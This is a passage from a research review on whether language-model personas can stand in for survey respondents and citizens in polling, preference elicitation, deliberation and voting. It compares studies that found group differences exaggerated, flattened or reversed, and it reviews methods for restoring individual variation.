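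One world values question asks whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. Real people at different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a gap of 74 points. The simulation also exaggerated how much confidence in banks varies with politics. Between 13 and 24 percent of real Americans in each political category have a great deal of confidence in banks, but a company relying on the simulation would think the divide was much larger.

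Chance also widens gaps. Suppose half of the people in each of seven categories agree with a statement, and a researcher samples 14 people from each category. The gap between the highest and lowest categories will average about 36 points, although the true gap is zero. Simulated answers may vary less than this, but chance probably still makes the typical inflation look somewhat larger than it is. The gap of 74 points is much harder to attribute to chance, since Chen and colleagues' 95 percent interval for it runs from 60 to 86.

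The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, built "digital twins" of its survey participants by giving a model their profiles and earlier answers. Smith and colleagues report in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one demographic detail at a time and found that every detail affected the models' answers, sometimes in ways that the human data did not support.

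### An audit that found groups too alike

In November, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Necessary for What?*. They studied when a researcher needs to give a model a real respondent's demographic record, using answers from 1,000 people in a 2019 Pew survey about economic inequality and 1,513 Americans in a 2023 survey about national identity. They gave eleven open models eight of a person's earlier answers, usually with 15 demographic details, and had each model assign a probability to each possible answer to another question.

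The audit covered pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least 5 points and by more than chance would explain. In the median model, the simulated difference was about a fifth of the real one. A statistical model trained on human answers, given the same information about each person, kept 74 percent of the typical difference in the Pew survey and 55 percent in the other survey.

The models did much better with people's circumstances than with their attitudes. In the Pew survey, the median model reproduced 76 percent of group differences in things like debts and savings, but only 22 percent of differences in opinion. For example, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a government priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

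The models reversed some differences between groups. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say the government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models had atheists as more likely to say so. Of the differences the models detected clearly, about one in nine were in the wrong direction.

Larger models reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Wang, Shan and Ku also tested three commercial models on the Pew questions, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5. The best language models reproduced about 60 percent of the real differences, compared with about 80 percent for the statistical model.

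Simulated estimates of overall opinion can also be wrong. In the audit, the open models' estimates were off by 22 to 51 percentage points when the models were given only each person's earlier answers. Adding the demographic details improved the median model by less than one point.

### Why gaps widen on some questions and shrink on others

The two studies chose different comparisons. Suppose the real gap between two groups is 4 points on one question and 40 on another. If a model produces a gap of 20 on both, it inflates the first fivefold and halves the second. Wang, Shan and Ku would exclude the small gap and find flattening. Chen and colleagues included questions on which groups hardly differ. On those questions, even a modest simulated gap counts as a large exaggeration.

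They also treated reversals differently. If a model swaps the positions of Catholics and atheists, the gap between the highest and lowest group stays the same size, so Chen and colleagues' measure of inflation doesn't change. They count wrong rankings separately. In the audit, the swap makes the difference negative, which moves the median towards zero.

The personas also differed. Chen and colleagues told the models each American's party and political views, and their most dramatic examples involve political views. The audit's Pew profiles gave 15 details, including religion and income but not party or ideology, so a model that relies heavily on political labels would have had less to exaggerate.

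A single tendency in a model could also produce both flattening and exaggeration. On a yes-or-no question, people within a group become more alike only if the group moves towards unanimity. A model could cause this by amplifying each group's majority, for example by raising its odds to the third power, which is a mild version of the effect that preference training can have.

| Real support in two groups | Real gap | Simulated support | Simulated gap | Overall support, real and simulated |
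|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 77% and 23% | 54 points | 50% and 50% |
| 90% and 70% | 20 points | 99.9% and 93% | 7 points | 80% and 96% |

The gap between the groups widens when their majorities disagree, though the total can stay exactly right if the groups are the same size. If the majorities agree, both groups approach unanimity and the gap closes. This would explain why Pew's twins exaggerated group differences and also made some answers look nearly universal. It doesn't explain reversals, which happen only when the model's picture of a group is wrong. Preference training has not been established as the cause, and Suchecki and Florès caution that earlier research on it does not show why their models' answers varied so little.

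The way a researcher writes the personas can also determine whether a simulation exaggerates or flattens differences between groups. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, simulated people from several countries with four open models. When a persona contained little more than a country, the divergence between countries' answers was 184 to 501 percent of the human level. When it contained many personal details, the divergence was 14 to 59 percent of that level, though some of this flattening may have occurred because the details were drawn without regard to country. The detailed method also scored best on most of the usual measures of accuracy, so a researcher who relied on them would often have chosen the method that lost the most cultural difference.

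The high figures are ambiguous in the same way as the shares explained by group. Suppose people in one country are spread evenly over the answers 1 to 5, and people in another over 2 to 6. A simulation in which everyone in the first country answers 3 and everyone in the second answers 4 preserves both countries' averages, but it would score 500 percent on Chae and colleagues' measure.

Across ten US and Canadian surveys, *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found that three leading models flattened group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. The models rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Their answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average. Some of that gap may come from the models misjudging overall opinion, since the average was taken from real people, but it is still a poor result for a method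 meant to show how groups differ.

The studies therefore measured different failures:

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson | Variety within a group | Too little |
| Chen and colleagues | Share of variation explained by group | Too high, for either of two reasons |
| Chen and colleagues | Gap between the highest and lowest group | Usually too large |
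| Wang, Shan and Ku | Differences between groups known to differ | Usually too small, sometimes reversed |
| Suchecki and Florès | Variation explained by a persona, and the rest | Too much explained, too little left over |

### People who differ from their group

Suppose a group's average answer on a scale from 0 to 10 is 6, and one member answers 2. If a model removes the variety within the group, the simulated version of that person answers about 6. If the model also exaggerates the group's difference from other groups, the answer may be 9. In both cases, nobody in the simulated group expresses that person's view.

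Making groups more alike would remove the person who answers 2 only if answers within the group also became less varied. If the group's average moved from 6 to 5 but its members stayed as varied as before, some of them would still answer 2. Wang, Shan and Ku did not measure variety within groups directly, but they did test whether the models' predictions followed the individual or the demographic profile. They gave the models one person's earlier answers with somebody else's profile. Among real people, the share who owned stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account was 45 percentage points higher for those with incomes of at least $100,000 than for those earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the median model, changing the income in the profile produced a difference of 51 points. When the researchers grouped the same predictions by people's actual incomes, the difference was 2 points.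 A model given the profile of a well-paid person who owns no stocks is therefore likely to predict that the person owns some.

Suchecki and Florès found much the same with attitudes. The models' answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for a profile, compared with 0.44 for real people with those profiles. But the models' answers correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with those of the particular person behind each persona. Answers this typical are useful for estimating a broad group's average but not for finding its dissenters.

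Models are especially inaccurate for people with unusual combinations of traits. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US political survey. The models relied heavily on party when predicting opinions and did considerably worse on rarer groups such as Black Republicans. Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Pew's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) also reports that its twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Simulated respondents would be especially convenient for groups that pollsters may struggle to reach.

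Asking the same persona a question again recovers little of the dissent found among real respondents. When Suchecki and Florès repeated their questions, the variation between runs was only 12 percent of the human variation that the personas left unexplained.

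## Can simulated constituents replace people when values are elicited?

A pollster who uses simulated respondents wants to estimate what people think. Some researchers go further and use the simulated answers to help decide how an AI model should behave, for example, or which policy a group should adopt. A simulated respondent used this way is a simulated constituent. Errors matter more here because a wrong estimate can lead to a decision before anyone asks the people it affects.

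One use of simulated constituents is to supply the preferences from which a model learns. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 American personas from Census Bureau survey records, added personality traits and values, and had GPT-4 write the rest. They then created 200 preference comparisons for each persona, or 317,200 in total. For each comparison, GPT-4 answered a question without a persona and then rewrote the answer to suit one. The researchers assumed that the persona would prefer the rewritten version. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two, it picked the rewritten version 96 percent of the time.

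That mostly shows that GPT-4 is consistent with itself. In a separate check, 80 people imitated 20 of the personas, and their choices agreed substantially with GPT-4's. Because the personas were invented, this suggests that humans and the model predict similar preferences for such a person, but it doesn't show that real people of that kind have those preferences. Castricato and colleagues offer the data as a test bed for methods of pluralistic alignment. Invented preferences may be good enough for that, but training a public assistant on them would be a bigger step.

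*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) uses simulated preferences to train assistants that offer help without being asked. Its personas come from US census statistics, but many researchers say little about whom their personas represent. Of the 63 studies reviewed in *Whose Personae?* (2025), only 35 percent explicitly discussed representativeness.

Basing training data on real survey responses seems to help. *PLURAL* (2026) compared such data with the same amount of data based on invented personas connected to India. The survey-based data reduced a model's average error by 18.1 percent, while the persona-based data reduced it by 7 percent.

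Simulated constituents can also speak for people who are absent. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool that transcribes a discussion live and adds simulated comments from relevant people who are not in the room. The researchers tried it in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to represent particular individuals in a group looking for consensus. The researchers consider a representative good if the group reaches the same decision as it would have if the person had taken part.

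### Predicting ratings of new statements

Ordinary voting needs a fixed list of options, but a group that wants to describe its views on abortion could choose among countless statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new statements and predict how each participant would rate them, based on what participants have written about their views.

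Suppose the program has to choose five statements for 100 people, so that each statement represents 20. It looks for the statement whose 20th-highest predicted rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it, then repeats the process with the other 80 until everyone has a statement.

Fish and colleagues proved that, if the predictions are perfect, this guarantees a stronger form of the justified representation that Hafid and colleagues used. If 20 people would all rate some statement at least 8 out of 10, at least one of them must receive a statement that he or she rates 8 or higher. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write on the subject.

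A few wrong predictions can remove this protection. Suppose 22 people share an unusual view, but the model mistakes three of them for supporters of a more common one. It then counts only 19, which is too few for the guarantee to apply. Earlier evidence on simulated respondents suggests that such mistakes are likely, since models tend to assign people the typical opinion of their demographic group. Basing the predictions on what participants wrote should reduce these mistakes but may not eliminate them.

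In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues produced five statements from the written opinions of 100 Americans and showed them to another 100. In the second group, 84 people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. Real people wrote the opinions and rated the statements, and the model stood in for them only between those two steps. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), uses GPT-4o to predict people's preferences. The paper acknowledges that the model's answers come with no guarantees and can be biased or depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

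### Methods that question or mediate between people

Other methods use a language model to interview people or help them find agreement. In Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot asks participants what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. It summarises each answer on a "values card". A person who begins with a slogan such as "pro-choice" might get a card about helping someone decide without imposing an agenda. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser in a particular situation, and these judgements connect the cards into a network called a moral graph.

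In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) elicited values from 500 Americans on three divisive questions. They reject averaging because it would discard what people have learned from experience. In the trial, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled the women experts in advance. A small group can therefore greatly influence the result, but only if other participants recognise its values as wiser. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented.

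The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, drafts statements that a group might accept. It predicts how participants would rank different drafts and combines the rankings using a voting rule. Participants rate the resulting statement, and the model revises it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, accepts this finding but argues that it could have arisen either because participants worked through their differences or because the model found wording that everyone could tolerate.

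*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) also starts from what real people wrote, including general principles for AI and reasons for preferring one answer to another. A model condenses these into a constitution, a list of principles used in training. The paper clusters the general principles with a method designed to keep different value groups represented. Each cluster must have at least three entries, so a concern that only one person raised could still disappear.

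| Method | What people contribute | What the model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| PERSONA | Census survey records | The preferences themselves |
| The Empty Chair | A live discussion | Comments on behalf of absent people |
| Generative social choice | Written opinions | Statements and predicted ratings |
| Habermas Machine | Written opinions and ratings of drafts | Drafts and predicted rankings |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | Interview answers and comparisons of values | Questions and summaries |

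The less people contribute, the more the result depends on whether the model already knows what they think.

### Do Korean personas think like Koreans?

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this with 640 Korean personas, four for each combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona also had a written life story. The personas chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from two national surveys.

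With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of real people choosing it by an average of 31 percentage points. The gap for the other five models was between 23 and 31 points. Nearly all of the GPT-6 Sol personas thought flexible work for parents was more important than higher parental leave benefits, but only 61 percent of real people did. Someone who knew nothing about Korea and guessed an even split on every question would have been off by only about 9 points.

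Adding detail to the personas narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap was 41 points without any persona, 30 with sex, age, education and region, and 31 when the life story was added. The personas were also unreliable about how groups differed. When real demographic groups disagreed, the personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with ties in the other 10.

The personas within each group were much too similar. For three questions, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol the survey's original list of eight or nine options and asked for each persona's first and second choices. Two personas with the same sex, age group, education and region gave identical pairs of answers 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with only 4 to 8 percent for two real people with the same characteristics. Careless answers probably account for some of the human variety, but the personas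 had different life stories, which should have made their answers differ too.

These results do not seem to depend on one way of asking. The average gap was still 31 points when the personas received the original questionnaire, and 33 points when the researchers compared American personas with Pew surveys.

### Changing sides without hearing anyone

A simulated assembly might still be useful if its members influenced one another as people do. *Artificial Utopia* (Oswald, 2025) proposes simulated citizens' assemblies as a safe place to test political ideas. To test whether agents respond to one another, Jang and colleagues put the personas in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds and privately reported its position after each round.

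Between 35 and 50 percent of the agents changed sides during the discussions, and on six of seven questions an even split became a clear majority. But the groups ended in nearly the same place when the researchers reran them as "sealed monologues", in which each agent could see only its own earlier remarks. For example, when GPT-6 Sol agents had to choose between protecting the environment and economic growth, an average of 5.7 out of six chose the environment in both versions. For five of the six models, the average difference between the two versions across questions was less than half an agent per group.

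Most of the change that looked like persuasion in these discussions happened without any influence from other agents, unlike in Granovetter's riot, where everyone except the instigator had to see someone else act first. Other agents had some effect on individual groups, mainly on the one question that divided the GPT-6 Sol personas, but those effects largely cancelled out in the averages.

Small changes to the instructions had a much larger effect. When a single line in the first prompt reminded each agent of its position, the share of GPT-6 Sol agents that changed sides fell from 48 percent to zero. For the other models, the share fell from 40–49 percent to 1–15 percent. A researcher could therefore make a simulated public look stubborn by adding that line, or open-minded by leaving it out.

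Two AI judges rated the monologues at least as highly as the discussions for reasoning, respect and concern for the common good, so ratings of conversation quality did not reveal the problem.

### A test against a real assembly

In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it studied the issue, and after three days of discussion. Jang and colleagues recreated the process with 498 agents based on real survey records. Each agent received a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion about the reactors.

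The table shows the percentage of those who chose a side who favoured resuming construction. In the last column, the agents spoke for three rounds without hearing one another.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57 | 59 | 59 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47 | 41 | 44 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 63 | 45 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43 | 39 | 49 | 48 |
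| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51 | 35 | 37 | 46 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89 | 61 | 43 | 49 |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but most agents in every model ended up opposing it. A forecast that the discussion would change nothing would have been almost exactly right.

The agents did better at showing which groups were more supportive. The models got the direction right in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons where real groups differed by more than five points. The agents may have done better because they had a party affiliation, which the earlier personas lacked. But the models' estimates for individual groups were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

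All six models correctly stated the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked them directly, so ignorance of the outcome was not the cause. The agents also gave little weight to one another's arguments. The same argument persuaded 81 to 93 percent of them when the prompt presented it as their own earlier remark, but only 10 to 57 percent when it came from another participant.

The simulated agents read only two short summaries and spoke three times, while the panel questioned experts and talked for three days. A simulation closer to the real event might do better after the discussion, but it would not correct the errors present at the start.

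### Five personas more varied than people

If agents are too similar, an obvious remedy is to base them on views that real people hold. Flechtner tested this after a larger study without personas, in which groups of five agents considered 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The larger study had 1,980 runs and used 11 combinations of models that newer ones have since replaced. In a third of the runs, the agents answered the survey twice with no discussion in between.

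Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two members' survey answers. It was about 18.8 among people at the start, but only about 6.5 among agents in single-model groups. Groups that mixed models from different companies reached about 9.5, about half the human level. The low figure for single-model groups is expected, since the agents in each group were copies of one model with the same instructions. The mixed-model result is more informative because it shows that changing the model added little variety.

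The study also measured whether a group's members reasoned consistently with one another. If two people agree about the considerations that matter, such as cost or fairness, they should agree to a similar extent about policies. The measure, called the Deliberative Reason Index, compares these two kinds of agreement for every pair:

DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ(C) − ρ(P)|

Here ρ(C) is the correlation between two people's ratings of the considerations, and ρ(P) is the correlation between their rankings of the policies. If the correlations are 0.8 and 0.2 for every pair, the score is 1 − 2 × 0.6, or −0.2. If both correlations are 0.2, the score is 1. Members can therefore disagree strongly and still score well, provided they disagree about the policies about as much as they disagree about the considerations.

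Real assemblies raised their score by about 0.099. Agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate raised theirs by about 0.029, even though their conversations scored almost as highly as human ones for respect and justification. The gains were largest on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The score fell on some contested ethical questions.

Flechtner then ran a pilot of 60 discussions on three of the topics, with personas based on real participants' answers. K-means sorted the participants in each assembly into five types, and a language model wrote a profile of each type's views. Every simulated group had one agent of each type. Starting diversity rose to 27.7, above the human level of 18.8, but the reasoning score fell by 0.058, which could be due to chance.

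The agents came to agree more about the considerations but no more about the policies. In the real assemblies on those topics, agreement on policies increased more than agreement on considerations. One possible reason is that each agent's profile also described which policies it would support. The agents kept these profiles throughout the discussion, and Jang and colleagues' results suggest that such reminders can keep a position from changing. The pilot was too small to settle this.

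### Why types can exaggerate diversity

The five types were more varied than the people they represented, even though grouping people usually removes variety. Flechtner did not test why, but the way the pilot constructed its groups may explain it.

Each type received one seat in a simulated group, regardless of its size. In an assembly on energy, the 29 participants fell into types of 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, so three of the five seats went to types that together contained only five people. Two participants chosen at random would belong to the same type about a third of the time, and would then probably have similar views, but two agents in the same simulated group never belonged to the same type.

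Giving each type the same number of seats can exaggerate variety even when every type is accurate. In the earlier example of 100 people who rated a proposal 2, 6 or 10, the variance was 6.84. A group with one person at each rating would have a variance of 10.67, 56 percent higher.

The profiles probably widened the differences further. Each was based on the five considerations on which its type differed most from the average participant, so it left out much of what the types had in common. The instructions to the model that wrote the profiles also described moderate differences as strong. In an assembly on Swiss healthcare, one type rated a statement about help with insurance premiums 0.64 standard deviations above average, and the instructions described this as "very high".

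The excess may be smaller than it looks, because the human figure of 18.8 is an average over all 12 assemblies and the pilot covered only three. Matching that figure would not prove that a group was representative, because a designer could reach 18.8 by mixing a few extreme agents with several identical ones. Equal seats may still be useful for hearing every kind of argument, but they are misleading as a guide to how many people hold each view.

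### Agents that supply arguments

Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to find arguments instead of predicting opinions. In the discussions between GPT-6 Sol agents, each agent gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in its first turn and 4.1 over the whole discussion. About three quarters gave reasons for both sides.

Simulated constituents don't have to be as accurate when they contribute arguments as when they vote. People can judge an argument on its merits without knowing how many others believe it, but a vote should count only if it reflects what someone wants. Participants in Fulay and Roy's student assembly said the simulated comments raised perspectives they had not considered, but they also found some of the comments too general and worried about relying on AI to understand other people.

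It is unclear whether the arguments include those that real minorities would make. Jang and colleagues could not check, because they had surveys of people's opinions but no comparable record of their reasons. A model might easily mention that evening buses help night-shift workers but miss that the last bus leaves ten minutes before a particular factory closes, which someone who works there would know.

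Flechtner would allow language models to summarise information, translate, and prompt people to think about neglected considerations. When models are used in these ways, people still decide what counts as a good reason. He objects when a group treats a model's contribution as the considered view of another participant.

### Can a fair voting rule absorb the errors?

Even if simulated constituents often misjudge individuals, a good voting rule might still produce the right collective result. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested this with AI proxies, models that vote in place of particular people. It simulated voters in US presidential elections and in a vote on how the Swiss town of Aarau should spend part of its budget.

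In the US elections, the proxies' choices were 84.5 percent consistent with those of real voters. In Aarau, where people chose among many projects, the figure was only about 6 percent on the real ballot. When the researchers combined the votes under two proportional rules, the winning projects were about 70 percent consistent with the real result on average, much more than under a rule that funds the most popular projects first.

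Equal shares, one of the proportional rules, divides the budget equally among voters. A project wins if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Suppose 100 residents have $100,000 to spend, so each controls $1,000. If 55 of them want a $90,000 park, it would be funded under a rule that starts with the most popular project. Under equal shares, the park's supporters control only $55,000 and cannot afford it, but ten people who want a $10,000 evening bus trial can pay for it.

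Cheap projects need few supporters under this rule, so they tend to win whichever residents vote. In a simulation where 80 percent of Aarau's voters abstained, 84 percent of the winning projects stayed the same. Proxies can therefore produce nearly the right result with little information about the voters, which makes the match between proxies and people less impressive.

There was better evidence for using proxies to represent people who were likely to abstain. Adding proxies for voters with little interest in politics recovered up to 50 percent more of the lost result than adding them for randomly chosen voters. But the proxies relied on survey answers about the kinds of projects each person preferred, and consistency fell most when the researchers removed that information. Majumdar and colleagues suggest limited use of proxies until more people take part themselves, and do not recommend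 replacing voters.

The rule also matters less when the errors are all in the same direction. Suppose 100 people are evenly divided between two candidates, and a model predicts 85 of their votes correctly. The predicted total barely changes if the 15 errors are split almost evenly between the candidates, but it becomes 65 to 35 if they all favor the same one.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) found errors of the second kind in simulations of three US presidential elections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted about 82 to 85 percent of individual votes correctly, but it underestimated men's support for the Democratic candidate by 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points and made the gap between men and women about three times its real size. Asking about each voter five times did not help, because Claude gave the same answer every time for more than 99 percent of them.

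An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community made some errors worse. For 2020, it raised Claude's overestimate of Democratic support among Native American voters from 12 to 26 points, although the data included only 89 such voters. Removing gender from the profiles reduced the largest gender error by 42 percent, but removing race increased the average racial error by 42 percent. Developers therefore have to test which details help in each case. This study did not use equal shares, so it does not show how much bias that rule could withstand.

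### Would accurate predictions be enough?

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) ask what would be lost even if AI representatives worked well. They accept that such representatives might follow people's wishes more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they argue that taking part in politics is valuable in itself, and that people cannot develop the habits of a good citizen by delegating the work to a machine.

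They also argue that predictions treat people's preferences as fixed. A system could reduce this problem by asking people again later, but that would not give them the experience of hearing someone they disagree with and changing their minds. Even a perfect prediction of what someone would say today leaves out what that person might come to believe after such a conversation.

People who lose may also refuse to accept the result. Anyone can understand a majority vote, but someone who loses because of an AI-generated consensus cannot inspect how the model reached it. This objection is strongest against systems that use a model to combine opinions. A public rule such as equal shares would make the counting clear, but a losing voter could still ask why the proxy voted as it did.

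Lazar and Manuali say that some of these democratic values matter much more for the use of state power than for a chatbot's conversational norms. Using simulated constituents is therefore easier to defend when choosing an assistant's tone than when choosing a nuclear policy. The objection is stronger for values that shape how an AI system treats people who disagree.

The Shin-Kori panel shows why it is a problem to give simulated constituents fixed preferences. The share of panel members who were undecided fell from 36 percent at the start to 3 percent by the end. At the start, an accurate proxy for an undecided member would have had no preference to report, because that person had not formed one yet.

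## What brings individual variation back, and how can it be checked?

Simulated constituents misjudge people partly because a persona contains little about how a person differs from the rest of their group. Researchers have tried to supply this missing variation in several ways, from methods that use no human data to the most demanding, which starts with a two-hour interview with every person it simulates.

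Simulated answers should be as spread out as real ones, and rare answers should turn up about as often as they do among people. Answers to different questions should also go together as they do in real individuals, and a simulated person who holds an opinion today should usually still hold it next week. A method can achieve one of these without the others. For example, raising the temperature or rewarding variety in training mostly affects the spread.

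### Describing the public instead of imitating it

The easiest method is to ask a model to write down what percentage of a group would choose each answer, rather than have it answer as one persona after another. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared these written percentages with the probabilities the same model gives each option when it has to pick one. They tested three open models on World Values Survey questions from 66 countries and regions.

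The models' written percentages had a more realistic spread than their answer probabilities. Average entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly spread, was 0.77 for real answers, 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' answer probabilities, and 0.83 to 0.87 for their written percentages. The written percentages are therefore slightly too even, which tends to make rare answers look more common than they are.

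An even spread of answers can also match a population by coincidence. When the prompt named no country, the percentages one model wrote matched Mongolia second best out of 66 places, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers to these questions are spread almost evenly, so an even guess comes close to them.

On 37 percent of the questions, the top answer in the written percentages was not the one the model would pick. Liu and colleagues therefore mix the two:

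mixture = w × answer probabilities + (1 − w) × written percentages

They choose the weight w so that the model's own pick usually stays on top. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, the top answers then agreed 96 percent of the time instead of 72 percent. But 34 percent of the mixture's answers would have to change to match human opinion, compared with 29 percent for the written percentages alone. The mixture is useful for describing how a model will behave, but a pollster would do better with the written percentages.

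However, percentages don't show how opinions combine in each person. If half of a town supports a park and half supports a tax cut, the same people could support both, or each half could support only one.

### Weighting agents to match survey totals

Another method uses published survey totals, such as the share of Americans who chose each answer. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) describes a program that writes up to 300 agent profiles, favouring attributes that make the agents' answers vary. It then weights the agents so that their combined answers come close to the real totals on most of a survey's questions. A penalty on the weights removes many of the agents. The researchers test the smaller panel on the remaining questions.

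Suppose 70 percent of the public says yes to one question, 40 percent says yes to another, and the program has three agents.

| Agent | Question 1 | Question 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 40% |
| B | Yes | No | 30% |
| C | No | No | 30% |

The weighted panel matches both totals exactly, but it contains nobody who says no to the first question and yes to the second. Up to 30 percent of the public could answer that way. Reweighting cannot add these people, because no agent in the panel gives those answers. Different panels can also match the same totals, so an agent's weight is not evidence that a real group of that size exists.

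Across 14 Pew surveys, the panel's average squared error on unseen questions was 0.014, which corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points. With the same weighting step, the squared error was 0.025 (about 16 points) when the researchers simply asked a model for diverse profiles, and 0.029 (about 17 points) when they used census-based personas. The weights made a large difference. In one survey, counting every agent equally raised the squared error from 0.009 to 0.033.

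The researchers also reweighted agents written for the United States to match totals from Hong Kong. On average, these agents did better than ones written for Hong Kong, probably because their answers were more varied. But the Hong Kong agents did better more often on questions where the two populations differed most. Wang and colleagues suggest using their method, which costs about 80 cents per survey, as a benchmark. Because the method uses no information about individuals, a simulation built from private records should at least outperform it.

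Weighted types can reproduce some links between answers. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) gave models ten prompts, each describing a person with one dominant value, such as power or tradition. The models' values were related to one another much as people's are, with an average similarity of 79 percent when every type counted equally. This rose to 83 percent when the researchers weighted each type by the real share of people with that dominant value. Up to 53 percent of people have no single dominant value, and a model without a value prompt represented them best.

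### Personas who disagree with their party

With totals broken down by party, researchers can work on the links between political opinions. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* that opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among personas as among real Americans. Raising the temperature or giving each persona a life story weakened these correlations, but mainly by making each persona's answers more random.

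Randomness can hide the problem because it weakens every correlation:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of answer 1 × reliability of answer 2)

Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between people. Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.3 in a human survey and at 0.6 among personas. A researcher can bring the personas' correlation down to 0.3 by adding noise until it makes up half the variance of each answer. But reliability is then at most 0.5, and a persona asked the same question twice will often give different answers.

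Bang and colleagues give each persona lasting differences. A program randomly decides how closely the persona follows politics, how much six basic values matter to them, and where they depart from their party. One strong Democrat, for example, is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate but noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. Personas who follow politics closely have no such departures, while those who rarely follow it have many. This reflects research showing that politically engaged people are the most likely to have consistent ideologies. The researchers then make each persona's answers more consistent and adjust them to match the totals for each party.

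The table shows results for the open model Qwen3.8-27B on a survey whose respondents answered again ten days later. All the simulated versions match the same party totals. The correlation error measures how far the simulated correlations are from the human ones.

| Respondents | Correlation error | Reliability compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic personas | 1.65 | 52% |
| Personas with a life story | 1.46 | 43% |
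| The same, made to answer consistently | 2.29 | 99% |
| Personas with lasting predispositions | 1.68 | 95% |
| A second human sample | 1.10 | 100% |

Personas with life stories look best until they are tested for consistency. Over ten days, real respondents switched sides on an issue 8.1 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent for personas with predispositions and 15 to 18 percent for those with the usual remedies.

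At 90 percent of human reliability, the new personas had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. Replacing the predispositions with hobbies and daily routines raised the error to 2.10, so longer prompts do not explain the result. The method did less well with GPT-6.1 Sol. When the researchers matched answers to party totals, a simple instruction to hold mixed views produced a lower error than the personas did.

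The predispositions are invented, so they recreate a pattern of individual differences but don't describe any real person. The method also needs the totals for every question it simulates, so it cannot show how common a view is.

### Training on survey answers

Developers can also train a model to reproduce survey results. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small Llama model on about 1,050 Pew questions. The target for each question was the full set of percentages instead of a single correct answer. Training minimised

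−Σ P × ln Q

where P is the share of people who chose each answer and Q is the model's probability for it. The sum is lowest when Q equals P. On new questions, the average error fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. Choosing the best single temperature for all the questions reduced it only to 0.17.

How well the training carried over to other topics depended on how closely those topics were related to the training topics. Jo also trained the model on open-ended questions from a game show, which reduced its creative ability. Before this training, the model gave none of the public's answers to about 30 percent of the questions. Afterwards, it still gave none of them on 20 percent of new questions.

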